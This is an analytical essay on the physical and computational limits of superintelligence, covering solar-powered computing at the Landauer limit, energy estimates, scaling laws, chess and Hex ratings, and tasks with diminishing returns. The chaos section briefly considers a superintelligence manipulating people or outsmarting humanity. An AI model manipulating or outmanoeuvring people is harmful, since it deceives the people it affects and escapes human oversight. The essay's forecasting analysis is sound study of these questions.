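If anything, the note's ceiling on energy is too low. Fourteen orders of magnitude above 3.5 to 10 gigawatts is between 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> watts, several hundred to a thousand times less than the Sun's output. This is partly because the ceiling includes at most 30% of all power for AI, and partly because it is rounded down.

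These gains would also arrive at very different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* expects software to improve first, because it can run on existing chips, while new chip factories take years to build. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year. At that rate, the number of chips would grow by 5 orders of magnitude in about 17 years and by 14 in about 47. Davidson and colleagues think much faster growth is conceivable, because fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. They add that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and that chips that can might take longer to make.

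### The Sun at the Landauer limit

One published calculation skips the engineering and asks how many bits the Sun's output could erase. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, imagines a Dyson sphere, a structure or swarm of satellites that surrounds a star and captures all its light. The sphere runs computers at 2.73 K, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky:

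1. The Sun emits 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and an ideal engine between the Sun's surface at 5,780 K and the sky at 2.73 K could convert practically all of it into work.
2. At 2.73 K, the Landauer limit is 2.61 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per bit.
3. Dividing the power by the energy per bit gives 1.47 × 10<sup>49</sup> erasures a second.
4. A human brain has about 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. If each updates 500 times a second, 8.07 billion people come to 10<sup>27</sup> updates a second.
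5. The Sun's figure is about 10<sup>22</sup> times larger.

The comparison with humans contains two mistakes that largely cancel out. First, it assumes 500 updates a second, the most a neuron could manage if it needs two milliseconds to recover after each spike. Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second would reduce humanity's total by a factor of 500 to 5,000. Second, it counts each synaptic update as one bit erasure. At 1 to 100 FLOP per update and 10 erasures per FLOP, a machine would have to erase 10 to 1,000 bits to calculate one update.

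The temperature is a bigger problem, because a surface at 2.73 K absorbs as much radiation from the sky as it emits and so can't get rid of any heat. The Sun would warm the computers until they radiated as much energy as they received. The power a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so a colder sphere has to be much larger. One commenter calculated that the sphere would need a radius of 1.45 × 10<sup>15</sup> metres, about 15% of a light-year, to stay at 4 K.

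Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the correct method. The temperature that determines the energy per erasure is that of the sphere's own surface. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the calculation becomes:

1. The sphere must radiate as much as it receives, so *L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴, where *L* is the Sun's output, *R* the sphere's radius and σ the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. This gives *R* = 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.
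2. The Landauer limit at 300 K is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, which would allow 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second.
3. An ideal engine between 5,780 K and 300 K converts about 95% of the energy into work, which lowers the figure slightly.
4. Light from a surface at temperature *T* carries away 4/3 as much entropy per joule as heat that flows into surroundings at that temperature. This raises the result to 1.7 × 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second.

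Wright explains that the factor of 4/3 does not break the Landauer limit, because some of the heat leaves in parts of the spectrum that behave as if they were colder than the surface.

The corrected figure is about 90 times lower than the forum post's, but the conclusion hardly changes. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain and 10 erasures per FLOP, modelling all living humans would take 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> erasures a second. The Sun could power 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as many. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, the margin is between 19 and 23 orders of magnitude. Even with chips only as efficient as today's, the margin would be about 14 orders of magnitude.

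The calculation sets a limit on erasures rather than on computing itself. The post's author later marked his result as too low after readers pointed out ways around the limit, including reversible computing. Wright adds that correcting errors would still require some erasures.

A colder sphere could do more computing with the same sunlight because, according to Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020), it extracts more work from the light and needs less energy per erasure. Cooling a sphere from 300 K to 4 K would allow about 80 times as many erasures but require 32 million times the surface area. A sphere at 600 K would have a sixteenth of the area of one at 300 K and still allow nearly half as many erasures. Because of this tradeoff, Wright finds that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of material.

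His formula also disposes of a popular design, the "Matrioshka brain", in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The number of erasures per second is proportional to 1/*T* − 1/*T*<sub>in</sub>, where *T* is the temperature of the shell and *T*<sub>in</sub> that of the radiation it receives. With one shell at 600 K and another around it at 300 K, the total is

(1/600 − 1/5,780) + (1/300 − 1/600) = 1/300 − 1/5,780,

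the same as for the outer shell alone. The inner shell takes over part of the work but adds nothing to the total.

Building even one shell is far beyond present engineering. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about as much material as the Earth contains, and one at 1.7 times that distance would need three times as much. A rigid shell would not be stable, so he has in mind a swarm of satellites. People have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, which block about 10<sup>-19</sup> of the Sun's light. Light would take almost half an hour to cross the larger shell, so, like Sandberg's Uranos, it would suit a vast population of minds better than a single fast one.

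### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion from a simulation of brain tissue. They think a superintelligence on present kinds of chip would need far more power than any industrial country has, and they put this into an equation:

*E*<sub>ASI</sub> = *E*<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*.

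*E*<sub>ASI</sub> is the power a superintelligence would need, and *E*<sub>brain</sub> is the brain's power, which the paper puts at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work. *G* is the number of humans the machine has to match, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them.

The result depends almost entirely on *f*. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex in fine biological detail. The computer drew 270 kilowatts and took over eight hours to simulate one second, about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. Scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan state that this makes the brain 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> times more efficient, although dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>. They multiply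 their figure by 30,000 to correct for the simulation's slowness, which gives *f* = 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

The calculation uses *s* = 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. To surpass a single human by that factor, a machine would need 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all eight billion humans together by the same factor, it would need 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts.

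An earlier draft, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, claimed that energy use "will prevent" superintelligence. The published version calls superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures, and suggests that machines modelled more closely on biology might succeed. The change was justified, because even the larger figure is only 2% of the Sun's output, which makes the energy requirement a practical obstacle rather than a physical limit.

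The weak point is the assumption that a machine has to perform as much computation as the simulation did. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they say it must match the complexity of the brain's computation, and they don't accept that clever programming could reduce the requirement. Running their scaled-up simulation in real time would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, some 400 times the 10<sup>21</sup> that Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need. The simulation tracks a neuron's chemistry to show how the cell works, and nobody has shown that thinking requires all that detail.

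Present data centres provide a rough test of *f*. If its value were right, New Carlisle's gigawatt would support about one 300,000th of a single human mind. Yet language models running at such sites write usable software and hold conversations with many people at once. Stiefel and Coggan would answer that success in limited domains does not count as human intelligence, as they say of navigating mazes and producing text. That answer supports their definition but gives no reason to accept the value of *f*.

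With other values for the computing a brain needs, the same equation gives very different results:

| Assumption | One brain's computing | Three times one human | Three times all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan | 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> W | 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> W | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> W |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s at Colossus 2's efficiency | 80 kW | 240 kW | 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> W |
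| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at Colossus 2's efficiency | 800 W | 2.4 kW | 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> W |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the central CMOS limit | 3.4 W | 10 W | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> W |

Every row except the first has enough power to match one human. Even if doing a brain's work took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could just about match one person.

Matching all of humanity is harder, and Stiefel and Coggan's objection is reasonable for present hardware. At Colossus 2's efficiency, three times humanity's computing would take more than five times the world's electricity, even using Carlsmith's central figure. But a superintelligence only has to exceed the best humans, which requires less computing than eight billion brains. And if chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit, surpassing all of humanity would take 80 gigawatts, about 2% of the electricity the world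 generates now.

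## How ability grows with computation

The ability of a machine with three times humanity's computing would depend on how its owners used that computing. They could run an existing mind faster, run more copies of it, or train a better one. The machine would not necessarily be three times as able as humanity, or even as able as one person.

### Running the same mind faster

A mind with higher serial speed and proportionally more operations per second gives the same answers sooner, or takes more steps before a deadline. The gain shrinks when the mind has to wait for something. Suppose researchers spend ten days of a 100-day project waiting for an experiment. If they thought a thousand times faster, they would finish the other 90 days' work in about two hours, but the project would still take just over ten days.

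Waiting also affects whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems can speed up software progress without new hardware, a hardware shortage would not stop AI from becoming very powerful very quickly. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Very fast AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. If a test run took three months, a researcher working at ten thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 2,500 years.

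Extra steps also add less ability when the possibilities multiply. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves each turn. Looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means a million. A program that checks every position would have to run a hundred times faster to search two turns further in the same time.

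### Running more copies

Extra copies need more hardware, but not faster hardware. How much sooner they finish a job depends on how much of it has to happen in sequence. If a fraction *f* of the work is unavoidably serial, *N* copies speed it up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*),

a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. With 5% of the work serial, ten copies finish about seven times sooner than one, a thousand copies finish 19.6 times sooner, and no number of copies reaches 20.

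Some jobs require far less serial work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated how best to spend additional computing on training. By their formulas, with a million times more computing, the network should be about 24,000 times larger and process 28 times as much text at each step, while the number of sequential steps should grow by only half. Later research changed this division, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, confirm that the network and the total amount of text should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of a thousand each in this example. The number of steps would then grow by more than half, unless each step processed far more text.

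Copies can also try the same problem independently. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts often follows ln(share) = *ak*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *a* and *b* are negative. With illustrative values of *a* = −1.6 and *b* = −0.3, one attempt solves 20% of the problems, ten solve 45%, a hundred solve 67% and a thousand solve 82%. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which answer is right, which is easy when the answer is a computer program with good tests and hard when it is a theory that would take years to check.

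A million copies of a machine could still achieve more than a million equally able people. Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that people cannot transfer the contents of their brains, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions to pool what they learn. Developers can copy what one machine has learned into another, and train a single system on experience that many copies gather at once. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person speaking non-stop would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

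### Training a better mind

The effect of computing on the quality of a mind is easiest to measure in language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text. Researchers measure their prediction error, or loss, by averaging −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error falls roughly as a power of the training computing *C*:

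*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>.

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of computing removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible error. If the exponent α is 0.05, then

1,000,000<sup>0.05</sup> ≈ 2,

so a million times more computing halves the reducible error. Halving it again takes another factor of a million.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve without a floor to the total error. Curves with a floor give a larger exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla, and obtained

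*L* = 1.82 + 482 / *N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085 / *D*<sup>0.366</sup>,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. If both grow in step, the reducible error falls roughly as *C*<sup>0.18</sup>. Halving it then takes about 49 times more computing, and a million times more computing divides it by twelve. Fogelson and colleagues use the original Chinchilla fit, which puts the computing needed for a halving at about 90 times.

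Even a twelvefold reduction in the reducible error can look small, because most of the total error is irreducible. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a total error of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. A million times more computing would lower the total to 1.83 and raise the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from 14% to 16%.

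Nobody knows whether the formula holds that far out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such power laws as local fits to data, since different experiments give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation between the smaller and larger runs grew.

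### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

A small reduction in error rate can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. If each step fails independently with probability ε, all *n* steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the longest task that succeeds at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. An error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and a rate of 0.5% allows about 138. On a benchmark of one-step questions, the same improvement raises the score from 99% to 99.5%.

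Fogelson and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the time horizon has grown so quickly. This measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The assumption that steps fail independently is crude, because a model that detects its mistakes can get further, and one that lacks a necessary idea may fail however reliable its steps are.

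Whether extra computing gives a lasting lead can depend on how ability is measured. Fogelson and his co-authors compare two developers whose computing grows exponentially at different rates. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions a model gets right, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. If the measure has no upper limit, as may be true of the length of task a model can complete, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is the amount of computing).

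### Playing strength in board games

Board games measure ability more directly, because programs can play each other. An Elo rating turns the results into a score, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex. He varied the network size, training length and board size (3 × 3 to 9 × 9). He saved the programs at many stages of training and rated the saved versions by having each pair play 1,024 games, with a perfect player setting the top of the scale. The strength of the best program at a given amount of training computing rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in that computing. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this rate was the same on every board size, though each step up in size multiplied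 the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each training run six times. Thompson and colleagues instead collected the records of historical programs; the chess records span 1957 to 2019.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold computing | Odds against an opponent with a tenth of the computing |
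|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 18 to 1 |
| Go (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 4 to 1 |
| Chess (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 4 to 1 |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 3.5 to 1 |

Neumann and Gros don't know why their slope is less than half the slope for Hex, but they suggest the type of game or the design of the network as possible causes. They also found that a network's prediction error was a poor guide to how its playing strength grew, even when they measured the error on positions from a program that had solved the game.

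Jones reports that a Hex program with twice its opponent's computing wins about two thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number won. He speculates that extra computing might give a program a larger pool of strategies to pick from, but says the similarity could be a coincidence.

These results look like diminishing returns on one scale but not on another. Each additional 242 points in chess takes ten times as much computing as the last, but also multiplies the odds of winning by four. By 2021 the best chess program was rated 3547, which is 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any human had reached. At the historical rate, less than a thousandfold increase in computing would account for that difference. A millionfold increase would add about 1,450 points, giving odds of more than 4,000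 to one, if the trend continued. The trend stops at perfect play in Hex and Connect Four, as it must in any game with a best possible score.

The chess slope probably overstates the effect of computing. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing and the rest to other causes, such as better algorithms. But software and hardware improved over the same decades, so comparing historical programs cannot cleanly separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues also note that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a study by Katja Grace of chess, Go and several other fields, in which better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.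 The experiments by Jones and by Neumann and Gros avoid this problem because all their programs used the same learning algorithm.

Practical tasks have shown a similar pattern, with each tenfold increase in computing bringing a modest, steady gain. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of protein shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale.

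### Recent language models

Language models have no single opponent to play, and they quickly reach top scores on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability grows. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, has 2.65.

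To isolate the effect of computing, the paper compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each family trained by a single method. Capability rose with the logarithm of training computing, by an average of 0.39 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through computing alone would have taken about 500 times as much computing. A millionfold increase would add 2.3 points, a little over two such steps. The slopes of the individual families give a range of about one and a half to two and a half steps.

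It is hard to say what two steps would mean in practice. The paper found that each additional point of capability went with a time horizon about 40 times longer, so a gain of 2.3 points would make it about 5,000 times longer. If error falls twelvefold, the simple model of independent steps predicts tasks only twelve times longer. The gap may be partly because the models that METR tested also differed in their software. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, and the gap between them shows how poorly anyone can predict ability from computation at that scale.

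A program can also use more computation to think longer about each question. In Jones's experiment, ten times more training made up for about fifteen times less search during play. He was surprised that the two were so interchangeable, and suggests this may be because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them. But for any one trained program, more search improved play only up to a point.

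Language models have followed a similar course. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and in the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled from April 2024, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. This is weak evidence that longer thinking helps, because the acceleration began some months before reasoning models appeared. The paper's method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

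According to Fogelson and colleagues, performance usually improves predictably with longer thinking over a substantial range, and then the returns diminish. They cite an analysis by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks. A mind that runs faster can think longer in the same time, so diminishing returns also limit what speed alone can achieve.

### How fast software improves

Better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computing, but estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. An older study found that the training computing needed for a given ability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly fall, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly developers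 can match an ability that others have already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to gain nine orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Older study, 2012–2023 | 3 | 19 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central figure | 6 | 12 years |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 7 years |
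| MIRI, high end | 60 | 5 years |

The low end of Davidson and colleagues' range for future software gains is nine orders of magnitude. The last column assumes that each rate continues, which is unlikely for the highest rates. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted a factor of 16 to 26 as a measure of the falling cost of a given benchmark score, but thought it overstated the progress in algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, the improvement could slow once developers are using the best data they can get.

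Some software gains also depend on how much computing is already available. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times implied by their separate effects.

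Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It needed 7.9 times less computing than its predecessor to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. When the results are extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, all the improvements together reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 3,360.

If Gundlach and his co-authors are right, the efficiency of software depends on the amount of computing, though calculations of effective compute treat the two as independent. More hardware would then make the same software relatively more efficient, and developers with a fixed amount of hardware would gain less from new software than the headline rates suggest.

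### Five hundred lifetimes of computing

Intelligence depends on more than the amount of computation, since AI systems have not overtaken people at everything despite using more computation to learn. By 2025 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A human lifetime takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate, so these runs used about 500 times as much. Even with the highest figure for the brain in his mechanistic range, they used about five times as much.

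These models outperformed people at some tasks but fell short at many others. By the conversion that Ho, Denain and colleagues propose, GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person three hours, while people routinely finish projects that take months. The gap has been shrinking, since the length of task that models could complete about half the time doubled roughly every five months in the same data. Still, 500 times the computing had clearly not produced 500 times the ability, or even the same range of abilities.

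The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which Griffiths compares to the early training of a machine because it gave people assumptions about the world that let them learn from little data. A machine has to acquire both the assumptions and the knowledge in one training run. Including evolution in the human total could shrink the factor of 500 or reverse it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much computation evolution was equivalent to.

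Critics can take the shortfall as evidence that computing is a poor measure of intelligence. If so, the physical limits on computing would be a poor guide to how able a machine could become. Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) shows how little raw computing guarantees. A learner with no prior knowledge could find the rule behind its data by testing every possible program, but each additional bit in the rule doubles the search. Lloyd estimates that the universe could have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations in its history. That many operations would guarantee success only for rules of up to about 400 bits, the size of 50 characters of plain text, and a million times more computing would add only 20 bits.

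Özkural's limit applies to blind search. A learner that builds on what it already knows only has to search for what is new, so he considers this kind of learning very important. Griffiths makes a related point with the Rubik's cube. Computers can solve any position in at most 20 moves by consulting a huge table. The fastest people need about 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet. The extra computation shortened the solution but didn't produce the understanding that lets people describe their methods so briefly.

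Davidson and colleagues instead interpret the shortfall as room for better software. If they are right, the physical limits matter more, because future software would get more ability from each operation than present software does. The brain is good evidence that more efficient learning is possible, but not that software could learn far more efficiently than the brain.

In the board-game experiments, more computing reliably produced stronger players when the learning algorithm stayed the same, which is evidence that ability depends partly on computing. But brains and machines run different software, so a slope measured on one kind of machine cannot be used to predict the difference in ability between a brain and a machine from the ratio of their computing. A better test would be a machine that learned as efficiently as a person and had 500 lifetimes of computing. Nobody has built one, and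 no person has had more than one lifetime to learn, so there is no direct evidence of how quickly the returns to more computing would fall for such a learner.

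## Tasks where more intelligence stops helping

Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person and had far more computing power could not improve on a task it already did perfectly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, describes two kinds of task that leave little room to outperform humans. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone good at them. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave plenty of room, so the gap between human and machine performance depends on the task as well as on the machine.

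### Solved games

Most adults can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer showed that checkers is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Yampolskiy cites checkers as a problem that allows no further improvement once someone has found the best play.

Chess is too large to solve completely, but databases now hold the best move for every position with seven or fewer pieces. In those positions, the most intelligent machine that physics allows could play no better than a program that looks up the answer.

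Perfect play means getting the best result a player can guarantee, but more skill can still help against an opponent who makes mistakes. For example, several moves may preserve a draw, but only one may set a trap that this particular opponent is likely to fall into.

### Searches that double with every bit

For some problems, nobody knows a method much better than trying every possibility. An encryption key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Suppose that a computer became 10<sup>22</sup> times more powerful. This is about five times the factor by which a computer at the Landauer limit, powered by the whole Sun, would exceed all living human brains. Since

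log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 73,

the computer could search keys only 73 bits longer than before. If it could just manage 64 bits at first, it would now manage 137, and a 256-bit key would still be far out of reach.

Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Walsh points out that no improvement in performance will change that. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve such problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. But he also expects that machines will only ever find approximate solutions to some classes of problems, and that better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

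I think this underestimates what a clever method can do. One example is the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If a computer that checks every route can handle at most 20 cities, 10<sup>22</sup> times more computing would only get it to 35. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter. Their methods rule out huge numbers of routes at once. For example, if the first half of a route is already longer than a complete route found earlier, no route that starts that way can be the shortest.

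Such shortcuts work because practical problems usually have structure. Neighbouring cities tend to be next to each other on the best route, so a program can ignore most of the alternatives. Mathematicians widely believe that every method for this problem is slow on some lists of cities, but those lists may rarely come up. A traveller may also be happy with a route 1% longer than the best, which is much easier to find. Encryption is different because its designers remove any structure an attacker could exploit.

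### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ, the error after a time *t* is about δe<sup>*t*/τ</sup>, where τ is the time it takes an error to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

*t* = τ ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring 10<sup>22</sup> times more precisely extends the forecast by τ ln(10<sup>22</sup>), or about 51τ. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, because each equal extension of the forecast requires multiplying the precision by the same factor.

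*You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that chaos limits how skilled a pinball player can be. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, 10<sup>22</sup> times more precision would let a player predict about 31 more collisions. Nobody could measure that precisely. A player who started with an error of one millimetre would have to locate the ball to within 10<sup>-25</sup> metres, ten orders of magnitude less than the width of a proton. Locating it to within the width of an atom would add only ten collisions.

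According to Heninger and Johnson, weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical averages for that place. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily and roughly linearly. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because exponentially more computing has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder.

The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, and a superintelligence could be better than people at finding them. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over a long period.

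*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* explains that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Someone who can't tell which days it will rain next month can still build a roof. A planner can also keep measuring and correcting its course, as a pilot does in turbulence, so it needs only short forecasts. Chaos therefore limits long-range prediction much more than it limits control.

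### Facts that need an experiment

If two theories fit everything anyone has observed, thinking alone cannot determine which is right. Someone has to make a new observation, and some observations take years. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000. A trial needs about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of including even one case. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial takes at least five years, however fast its designers think.

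In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance. Its reasons included the time needed for clinical trials and regulatory approval. It added that the country doesn't routinely track colds across the population, so even if infections did halve, that might be hard to demonstrate. A more intelligent system might have given a better estimate, but it could not have produced the missing infection records.

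It is hard to know in advance which facts need a new experiment. Finding a protein's shape once almost always required measuring it in a laboratory. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to sceptics of superintelligence, states that people's predictions of protein shapes levelled off at about 40% accuracy, while DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, so those measurements contained more information about new proteins than people had managed to extract.

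### How far the best chess player is from perfect

Chess ratings allow a rough comparison between the range of human ability and the room for improvement above it. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding gives a beginner an Elo rating of about 300 and a perfect player about 3600. The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which is almost 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below the perfect player.

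Vinding uses this to question the idea that all humans fall within a narrow band far below what is possible. He adds that computers needed more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. He doesn't claim that chess is representative of other abilities.

The figure of 3600 for perfect play needs some caution, since the best program of 2021 was only 53 points below it. A perfect player would then score just 58% against that program, which is possible because very strong programs often draw with each other. But engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines, and people against other people, so subtracting one from the other gives only an approximate gap. Vinding's comparison would still hold despite a moderate error, because the gap between Carlsen and perfect play would have to be more than three times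 as large to match the gap between him and a beginner.

Handicap games give a different impression of how much room there is for better play. Some versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero start the game without one of their pieces. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Blitz games here give each player about three minutes plus two seconds a move, while classical games last hours.

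| Missing piece | Opponent | Speed | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | Classical | Behind 4 to 3 with one game left |

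In blitz chess, the engine's advantage over top grandmasters is worth more than a rook, which would normally decide a game between equal players. The advantage is much smaller when people have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference between blitz and classical play at about 600 Elo points at rook odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that engines can now give the best humans a handicap of 2.4 pawns, where a knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five. When computers first overtook the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human back ahead.

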